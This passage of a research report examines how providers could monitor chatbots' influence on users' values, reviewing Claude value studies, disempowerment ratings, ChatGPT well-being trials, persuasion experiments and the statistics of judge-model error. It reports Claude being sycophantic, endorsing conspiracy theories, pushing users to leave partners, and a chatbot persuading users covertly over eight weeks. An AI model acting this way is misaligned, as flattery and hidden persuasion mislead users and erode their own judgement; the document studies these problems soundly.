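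The judge model found 3,307 different values on Claude's side and 2,483 on the users' side. Helpfulness was Claude's most common value, appearing in 23.4% of the 308,210 conversations, and transparency came third, at 17.4%. Neither was among the users' ten most common values. The table shows the six values in the top ten on both sides, starting with the one users expressed most often.

| Value | Share of conversations where users expressed it | Share where Claude expressed it |
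|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | 16.6% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy | 1.4% | 5.3% |

The analysis found no values for Claude in 1.4% of conversations and none for users in 54.9%. Much of this difference probably comes from the stricter rule for identifying users' values.

Another prompt in the same study shows how much the rule matters. To classify how Claude responded to users' values, the judge model first considered what values the user "expresses or strongly implies". By this looser standard, users expressed values in 64.3% of conversations, compared with 45.1% under the strict one. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the conversations and the judge model were the same. The gap of 19 percentage points is far larger than the half-point rise in the invented example.

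### Why mirroring makes influence hard to see

Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in 43% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and resisted them in 5.4%. Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, in which the user and Claude express the same value in a conversation. Among conversations where the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

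These figures count only identical labels, so they miss pairs such as "clarity" and "clear communication". Some individual values had much higher rates. When a user expressed professionalism, Claude did too in 69% of cases, compared with 23% of all conversations. The relative increase was larger for authenticity. Claude expressed it in 6% of conversations overall, but the published pair counts imply that it did so in about 43% of those where the user expressed it.

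Mirroring looks the same whether Claude picked up the value from the user or the user picked it up from Claude. The task may also have led both to express it, as when a user wants an advert that sounds authentic and Claude writes one. Huang and colleagues did not record which side expressed a value first. They often assumed that Claude was following the user, since the user writes first and Claude is there to help. That assumption is reasonable for a study of Claude, but influence monitoring would have to test it.

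In the July 2026 study, a judge model labelled both users' values and Claude's. Anthropic then adjusted for the users' values to isolate differences between versions of Claude. If Claude's replies had already changed what users wrote, this adjustment would remove some of the influence that monitoring is meant to detect.

Mirroring can also hide influence in the average. Suppose Claude strengthens the values each user already holds, so that ambitious users become more ambitious and family-minded users more devoted to their families. A yes/no question about achievement would get the same answers as before, and even an average rating might not change. A provider could detect this shift by publishing how many users got each rating from 1 to 5, since more users would get the highest and lowest ratings.

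Labeling only the user's opening message partly solves the problem of telling whether the user or Claude expressed a value first, because that message comes before any reply in the conversation. If the values in opening messages changed over the months, the judge model could not be mislabeling an echo of Claude's latest reply as the user's own view. But opening messages are short, and many people don't explain their reasons until Claude asks.

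Privacy rules also made mirroring harder to study. The tool releases only totals, so Huang and colleagues could relate just two features at a time, such as users' values and Claude's. To include the type of response, they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations and process each response type separately. An analyst checking whether achievement was rising only in career advice, and only with one version of Claude, would face the same problem.

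### Invented attitudes and overstated problems

A judge model that has to give an answer may invent one, as in the earlier example about running. According to Anthropic's August 2026 guidance, the same happens with criticism. If asked for a fault in a conversation where Claude behaved properly, the model will find one, however small, and state it plainly.

A values monitor could easily have this problem with a question such as "What does the user neglect for the sake of work?" For Omar, the answer would be his family. The monitor might give the same answer for someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula on a Saturday. Anthropic suggests adding a "nothing notable" option and first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations where the question applies.

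The tool also tends to overstate problems, partly because the prompt for naming clusters slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and partly because Claude tends to report even minor issues. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster of messages like Omar's could get a name about sacrificing family for career success, even if most of the people in it had only asked for a polite text.

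Fixed questions avoid the problem of cluster names, but the judge model may still be biased towards the more worrying answer. If a new version of the judge were less biased, users would appear to have become kinder to their families even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

Because the tool's published accuracy figures cover only topics, a values facet also needs tests of its own.

### How often models and people agree

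Huang and colleagues tested their labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Reviewers judged the user values acceptable in 75 of them (93.8%), but they could see the model's answer and reasoning when they decided. This makes the test lenient, because a reviewer could accept "kindness" for Omar's message one day and "dedication to work" the next. The researchers also did not measure how often reviewers agreed with each other.

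Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, ran a stricter test on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two people labelled each text independently and chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. With ten roughly equally common values, chance agreement is about 10%, so κ is (0.624 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.58. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

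On average, 20 language models picked the reference value 68.3% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model matched the reference 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the human labels. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers chose texts on which two other models had agreed. Every text also had a reference value, so the test didn't measure whether a model can tell when no value is present.

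The mistakes followed a pattern. Models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to you), but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. As a result, universalism made up only 5.8% of the models' answers, although it made up 10% of the texts. The mistakes also varied between models. One model labelled 71% of the texts about pleasure as novelty, while another labelled 66% of the texts about novelty as pleasure. Replacing one model with the other would make it look as if users' values had changed a lot.

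In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, a judge model using a two-stage method agreed with human labels on 240 examples with a κ of about 0.62. This was lower than the agreement between two people, which was 0.75 on whether a value was present and 0.81 when they also labelled the stance.

All these tests concern the value expressed in a text. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) found that it is harder to infer what a person values in general. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with a companion chatbot over several weeks, writing about 160 messages each on average. They also filled in the 57-item questionnaire, and a language model filled it in for each of them using only their chats.

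The model's answers matched people's exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. If both had picked points at random, the figures would have been 17% and 44%. Exact matches were more common for achievement (46%) than for wealth (22%) or tradition (19%). The model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

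Some errors came from missing information. One participant rated national security 5 out of 6 in importance, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Others came from reading too much into details. Another participant rated wealth a 5, but the model inferred that he cared little about it, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

The questionnaire was also imperfect, since some people realised they had misread its questions and a quarter preferred the model's profile to their own. But Yun and colleagues found that the model's explanations could be too persuasive. After reading why the model had given national security a 2, one participant began to doubt his own answer. If a provider checked its labels by asking users whether they agreed with them, it would probably overestimate how accurate the labels are.

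### What the words leave out

People also show different values to different audiences. Koo and colleagues collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and built a separate value profile for each relationship. Using the profiles alone, they matched other conversations to the right relationship with twice the odds of guessing. A chatbot is another audience, so someone may write to it mostly about getting ahead because it helps with their job, and discuss other concerns with their sister.

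Most conversations with a chatbot also reveal little about the user's values. Huang and colleagues removed 56% of their 700,000 conversations as mainly factual, and more than half of the rest contained no explicit user value, which left about 139,000, or one in five. Many of the values in those conversations were standards for a piece of work. In one of their examples, from the public WildChat collection, a user wants shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes, and the judge model records "clarity, conciseness, efficiency". These are qualities the user wants in product titles, and they are very little evidence of how the user ranks achievement and family.

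The most common user value, authenticity, has a similar problem. It appeared most often when users were creating marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials. In many of these conversations, the user may have wanted the text to seem authentic, or wanted to seem authentic to an employer.

In another WildChat example, a user insists that currency trading is forbidden in Islam and asks for a trustworthy text that a human could have written. The judge model recorded the values "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". Those labels may be right, but a student writing an essay or a copywriter working for a client could have sent the same message.

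Huang and colleagues told the judge model to ignore values in text that users had pasted in for editing. But people don't always say where a text comes from. A user playing a ruthless king in a story may write pages about power, and someone quoting their father's views on duty may disagree with all of them.

Omar's message has this difficulty too. He wrote it to get a text he could send his mother and had no reason to explain himself to Claude. The project may be due on Monday, or it may be an excuse to avoid a difficult weekend.

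## What studies of influence in real conversations have found

Some researchers have gone beyond labelling users' values and looked for signs that chatbots influence users. For example, *Who's in Charge?*, which Sharma and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, rated single conversations with Claude. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed ChatGPT users over time and ran a randomised trial, but they studied emotional use rather than values.

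### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues say a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

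The pressure to rank economic needs higher is the closest of these to what influence monitoring would look for. To confirm that the pressure had changed someone's values, a researcher would need to know what the person valued beforehand, which a transcript rarely shows. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning conditions in which disempowerment could happen. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and explains the illness to them. That position creates potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses it.

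For values, the potential is rated by how far users hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values is rated mild. Regularly asking for verdicts, such as whether one is a good person, is rated moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgement to Claude is rated severe.

These ratings would not reveal whether Claude was pushing users' values in a particular direction, because a conversation gets the same rating whether Claude tells the user to put their career or their family first. The definition also leaves out some changes that a monitor would want to count. If someone thinks a decision through with Claude and sincerely concludes that family matters more than they had realised, their values have changed without their being disempowered.

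### Screening, rating and clustering

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly selected conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of *actual* disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. Finally,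 it summarised the relevant behaviour, and the researchers clustered the summaries using Clio's method.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, giving 350 ratings in all. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test on a four-point scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only when the right answer was "severe".

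In a separate test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screening step removed 11.7% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for distortion potential, so the published rates may be a little low. Some ratings were also wrong. Among 539 conversations that Opus flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master".

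### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Severe cases were rare. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None |
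| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowered the overall rate. If a values monitor reported only a figure for all conversations, a large change in relationship advice would barely affect that figure.

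Users usually asked Claude for the judgements it gave. In the clusters about values, they asked questions such as "am I wrong", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the users to leave them. Few users pushed back. Conversations involving distorted beliefs tended to escalate as Claude confirmed each new suspicion, but those about values mostly stayed at the same level.

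Unlike the ratings, these descriptions include the direction of the advice. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude repeatedly told people that they deserved better and should end the relationship. If advice like this leaned the same way across many users, it could plausibly shift their values towards self-protection and away from commitment. We can't tell from the study whether it did, because the conversations don't reveal what those users later came to value.

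### Why finding no distorted values is weak evidence

Opus detected actual distortion of beliefs in about 720 conversations and of actions in about 270. In some, users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. In others, they had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Opus detected no actual distortion of value judgements.

Finding no cases of actually distorted value judgements is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because Opus checked for actual distortion only where the potential was moderate or severe, which for value judgements was about 7,900 conversations. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, about 2% showed signs of actual distortion. The same rate would have produced around 160 cases for value judgements. Such cases may be rarer, but the method was also much less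 likely to detect them.

A conversation shows that a message was sent when the user says so, but it shows a distorted value judgement only if the user realises that the judgement was not their own and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted completely would see the new values as their own and have no reason to complain, so the method is likely to miss the most successful influence.

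The researchers also could not properly test the part of the classifier that covers values. They refined the prompts using a handful of real examples of distorted beliefs and actions, but found no real examples of distorted values. The classifier must have flagged some cases in the separate feedback data, since the paper reports their approval ratings, but without a confirmed example to compare them with, it is hard to know whether those labels were right.

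### One transcript at a time

Because of privacy restrictions, the study analyzed each transcript separately. Suppose Joanne, the nurse with the job offer in Bristol, asks Claude about the salary in January, about Mark's objections in March and about moving out in May. Each conversation might be rated "mild", but someone who read all three might notice that she began by asking for information and ended by asking Claude to decide. The study could not have linked the three conversations, even if all of them had been in the sample.

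This limit also affects the ratings. The definitions of "moderate" and "severe" use words such as "regularly" and "systematically", but the judge model could detect a habit only within one conversation. A person who asked for one moral verdict in each of 50 short chats could be rated less dependent than someone who asked for five in one long chat. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying several sessions together, interviewing users and running randomised trials.

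### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers looked for a trend in conversations where users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Clicking either one shares the conversation with Anthropic, which keeps it for longer. The sample had 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 42,900 from each full month.

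The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most clearly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers applied the same classifier to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, so the new models are an obvious possible cause.

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to new models. It built up over months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, different people may have started giving feedback, or the same people may have started rating different conversations. Signs of vulnerability rose especially fast, and the researchers think it unlikely that users' lives had become so much harder in a year.

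Better models could have produced the rise without any change in how they handled personal advice. Suppose that users submit 50,000 conversations a month and 1,000 of them, or 2%, have disempowerment potential. If Claude then makes fewer coding mistakes and users submit 25,000 fewer complaints, the same 1,000 conversations make up 4% of the total. The feedback data are consistent with part of this explanation, since the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while software development became a smaller part of the sample.

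A change in topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, such as relationships and mental health. But users who discussed their relationships in November may differ from those who did so in January. The trend is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence about whether any individual became more dependent on Claude.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

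Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of the conversations in the feedback sample. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion, and for those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where the classifier found actual distortion of values or actions, probably because users in those conversations often expressed regret.

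A provider therefore can't rely on satisfaction scores to detect influence. People seem to like having their judgements confirmed, and may object only if they later notice a problem. The ratings apply to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies.

Feedback can also affect how companies train future models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 made-up prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering.

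### Following heavy users of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, linked conversations from the same person. They built 25 classifiers, which work much like yes/no facets, to detect emotional cues such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Five broad classifiers ran first, and the 20 narrower ones ran only when a related broad one gave a yes. This saved a lot of computing on conversations with little emotional content, such as those about spreadsheets. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them.

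The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group of "power users", whom they followed for the rest of the study. They stored the classifier's labels under each person's internal user identifier but did not keep the text. This produced a pseudonymous panel of about 6,000 users, after the researchers excluded those who mostly spoke languages other than English.

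For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers calculated the share of the day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{share on day } t \approx a + b\,t$$

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the slope, or the average change per day. If pet names appear in 10% of a user's conversations at first and 40% after 90 days, *b* is about a third of a percentage point per day. Most users had slopes that were near zero or negative, while a small group had positive slopes.

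A set of individual slopes is much more informative than one average, because rises and falls don't cancel out. If the classifiers had asked about achievement and family, this would have been close to the panel that influence monitoring needs. The slopes still have several weaknesses:

- On a day with two conversations, the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some users will therefore appear to be changing by chance.
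- People entered the group on an unusually busy day. Some of the falling slopes may just reflect a return to their normal habits.
- The researchers did not know what else was happening in people's lives. They could not tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from something like a divorce.

Emotional use was also very uneven. Most power users triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a few did so in more than half their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in an average or a sample of the whole platform. In the invented example of a million users, a chatbot that could influence only the 10,000 most attached would have to change half of them to produce the half-point rise.

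The researchers also compared the classifiers' results with a survey of about 400 mostly English-speaking power users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional cues, which is useful evidence that the classifiers measure something real. But the respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so they may not be typical even of heavy users.

### What the randomised trial added

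To test cause and effect, the same team recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, which 981 completed. Participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data and used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, making nine groups of about 109 people. The trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

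Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning signs of addiction to ChatGPT. On average, participants were less lonely at the end but socialised less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. However, people who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about topics of their choice, though these differences faded with longer use.

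People who used ChatGPT more also became less sociable over the month, with a correlation of −0.22. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so heavier use may have made them less sociable, or becoming less sociable may have led them to use it more. Participants who were less sociable at the start also tended to use it slightly more.

The trial helped explain why, in the logs of ordinary traffic, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice. If a values monitor compared users who had chosen between two versions of a chatbot, existing differences between those users could likewise be mistaken for the chatbot's influence.

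More than 60% of the trial's recruits did not complete it, which could have made the groups less comparable. Phang and colleagues also note that 28 days may be too short for a measurable change, and that assigned topics may feel unnatural.

### Studies from 2026

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, used the same trial to study something closer to a shift in values. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those with no set topic, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Both changes were negligible among those assigned to non-personal topics.

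This is the best evidence here that chatbot conversations can push many people's preferences the same way, because it compares randomly assigned groups. But wanting to confide in a chatbot is a preference about one kind of situation, and a person could develop it without caring any less about friendship. Shi and colleagues also caution that people's stated preferences may not match their behavior.

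Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed single conversations. The researchers started with a million from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the figures. In about 38,000 of these, users asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

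These figures measure Claude's behaviour, not its effect on users. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Keeping only one conversation per user makes the sample fairer but removes the repeated conversations that could show a person changing.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for much longer, using surveys and no logs. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study adjusted statistically for dropout, but the adjustment works only if its model of why people drop out is roughly right. Participants also chose for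 themselves whether to use the service, so some could have come to rely on it more because their lives were getting worse.

The surveys did reach people who had stopped using chatbots altogether (108 of the 439 who returned). A provider's conversation logs would have no later data on these people, so monitoring based on those logs could not show whether any earlier influence on them had lasted.

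## How small a shift could be detected

In experiments, one conversation has shifted people's priorities by much more than the half-point rise in the example of a million users, but only briefly. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by about one percentage point. To detect a half-point shift, a monitor would need a very large sample and a judge model whose error rates hardly change.

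### The size of effect to expect

Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots without instructing them to persuade anyone. The instructions mentioned no values and prohibited recommendations. The study randomly assigned 200 US adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. The dilemmas came from real Reddit posts and set a person's own interests against other people's. Participants then wrote advice for the person in the post and filled in a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. They did the same, without a chatbot, for one dilemma before the chat and another after it.

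Compared with the readers, people who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards "personal focus" on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Personal focus combines values such as achievement and independence. All three chatbots moved the average in the same direction. One task later, the difference from the readers was close to zero.

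The chat took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 0.37 points between two groups, so it could easily have missed a small lasting shift.

To compare these results with the half-point rise, suppose that users' priorities follow a bell curve and the top 20% get a yes for achievement. If everyone's priorities shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, that share would rise to between 32% and 37%. It would reach 20.5% with a shift of only 0.018 standard deviations.

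Teng and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion on 53 people, who rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In five-minute chats, a chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and were 4.7 two weeks later. The further changes over those two weeks were too small to distinguish from chance.

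The neutral chats had no effect, but they were about unrelated topics such as cats and dogs, so they don't show that a chatbot can discuss a moral question without influencing the user. The chatbot pushed people toward milder ratings, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation for the shift.

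*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to everyday use. Its 3,160 participants had already used a chatbot built by the researchers for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the opinions that people in one group held about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes/no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for a single openly persuasive conversation.

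The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Values may also be harder to shift than attitudes, such as an opinion about one policy. Still, a shift of one percentage point is a more realistic guide for a monitor than the large effects that appear right after a conversation.

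In both persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. It therefore pushed people in opposite directions, and much of its influence would have cancelled out in an average.

### Passing and lasting shifts

Most effects that researchers measured again later had faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that most of the effect of a five-minute chat was gone within a week. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months, though it was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

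Fading matters because a monitor reads what people write during conversations, when a passing shift is strongest, and could mistake that shift for a lasting one. If a new model nudged users towards valuing achievement while they chatted, but the effect was gone an hour later, the monthly figure would rise when the model came out and stay higher, even though nobody's values had lastingly changed. Opening messages would also help distinguish the two, since a lasting shift should appear in them and a passing one mostly should not.

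Whether lasting effects add up is a further question. In a simple model, each conversation adds a shift *s*, and a fraction *k* of the accumulated shift is left by the next conversation. After many conversations, the total levels off at

$$\frac{s}{1-k}$$

If 40% of the effect remains by the next conversation, roughly the one-month figure above, someone who had one such conversation a month would end up with about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If 90% remains, the total would be ten times the single effect. Both totals depend on every conversation being equally persuasive, which may not be true if people get used to the arguments.

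There is little direct evidence of such growth. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income every week and found no clear increase over time, though only a third of the group had seen a mention of it in the first five weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and considered it more useful with each session, but these opinions of the chatbot could improve without any change in what people value.

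### How many conversations it takes

Any sample differs from the whole by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* conversations from different users, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true share of 20% and 12,500 conversations, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points. The difference between two such months has a standard error of about 0.51 points, because both estimates contain sampling error.

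Analysts usually choose a sample size that limits two kinds of mistake. Testing at the 5% level means that, if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that the test will detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. To detect a change from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, each month needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

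conversations, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20.0% to 20.5%, the answer is about 100,000. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many conversations.

These must all be *relevant* conversations, in which the user reveals something about achievement and obligations to others. The table assumes that 5% of all conversations are relevant. This is close to the figure in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which found that users asked what to do in their personal lives in about 6% of Claude conversations.

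| Conversations sampled per month | Relevant conversations | Standard error of the difference | Smallest rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 12,500 | 0.51 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 0.25 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 million | 100,000 | 0.18 points | 0.5 points |
| 8 million | 400,000 | 0.09 points | 0.25 points |

The sample in the first row is about as large as those Anthropic analysed for each outside team in 2026. With a sample that small, a monitor would detect a real half-point rise only about one time in six. When it did, the measured rise would be at least twice the true one, because the test only detects measured differences of at least 1.0 points.

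A large provider could analyze two million conversations a month. At the 2024 price that Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, this would cost about $1,000. Narrower subjects are much harder to study. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion. At that rate, finding 100,000 conversations about abortion would require a sample of about 250 million.

The formula also assumes that every conversation comes from a different person. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) uses the standard adjustment for repeated answers from the same people:

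$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If 20,000 people supply five conversations each and *ρ* is 0.5, the 100,000 conversations give about as much precision as 33,000 from different people. Any noise the provider adds for privacy increases the required sample further.

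Pinterest runs a similar system every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A language model labels samples of the posts people see, and the company estimates what share of views went to posts that break its rules. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. A rise from 20.0% to 20.5% is a relative change of 2.5%, which is below that range. Dobi and colleagues also report that labelling decisions and changes in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does. A larger sample would not reduce the variation from those two sources.

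### When the judge model makes mistakes

A judge model can miss a true yes or give a false one. Its sensitivity is the share of true yes cases that it labels yes, and its false-positive rate is the share of true no cases that it labels yes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship, which in these terms is

$$\text{observed share}=\text{true share}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true share})\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

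Suppose the sensitivity is 90%. The table compares a real shift in values with a small change in the judge.

| | True share | False-positive rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 20.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Users change, judge stays the same | 20.5% | 5.0% | 22.4% |
| Judge changes, users stay the same | 20.0% | 5.5% | 22.4% |

The cases in the last two rows look the same in a monthly report. A half-point increase in false positives adds 0.4 points to the observed share, because it applies to the 80% of users whose true answer is no. More data would make the analyst more confident that something had changed, but it wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

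Even steady errors make a shift harder to detect. They reduce the half-point rise to a measured rise of about 0.43 points, which increases the required sample from about 100,000 relevant conversations to 150,000.

If the analyst knows the error rates, the equation can be rearranged to recover the true share:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

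The error rates are hard to measure precisely enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge model that decided whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar had a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The false-positive rate is based on three mistakes in 94 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the analyst divides by the difference, 0.3, which more than triples any error in the observed share. This could be a serious problem because judge models are less reliable on values than on topics.

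### Keeping the judge steady

The simplest precaution is to use the same judge model, instructions and settings throughout. A provider can do this with its own models, but outside researchers often can't, because companies may update or retire a model without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025).

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. On the bell curve from earlier, a shift of that size would raise a share of 20% to about 29%. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each.

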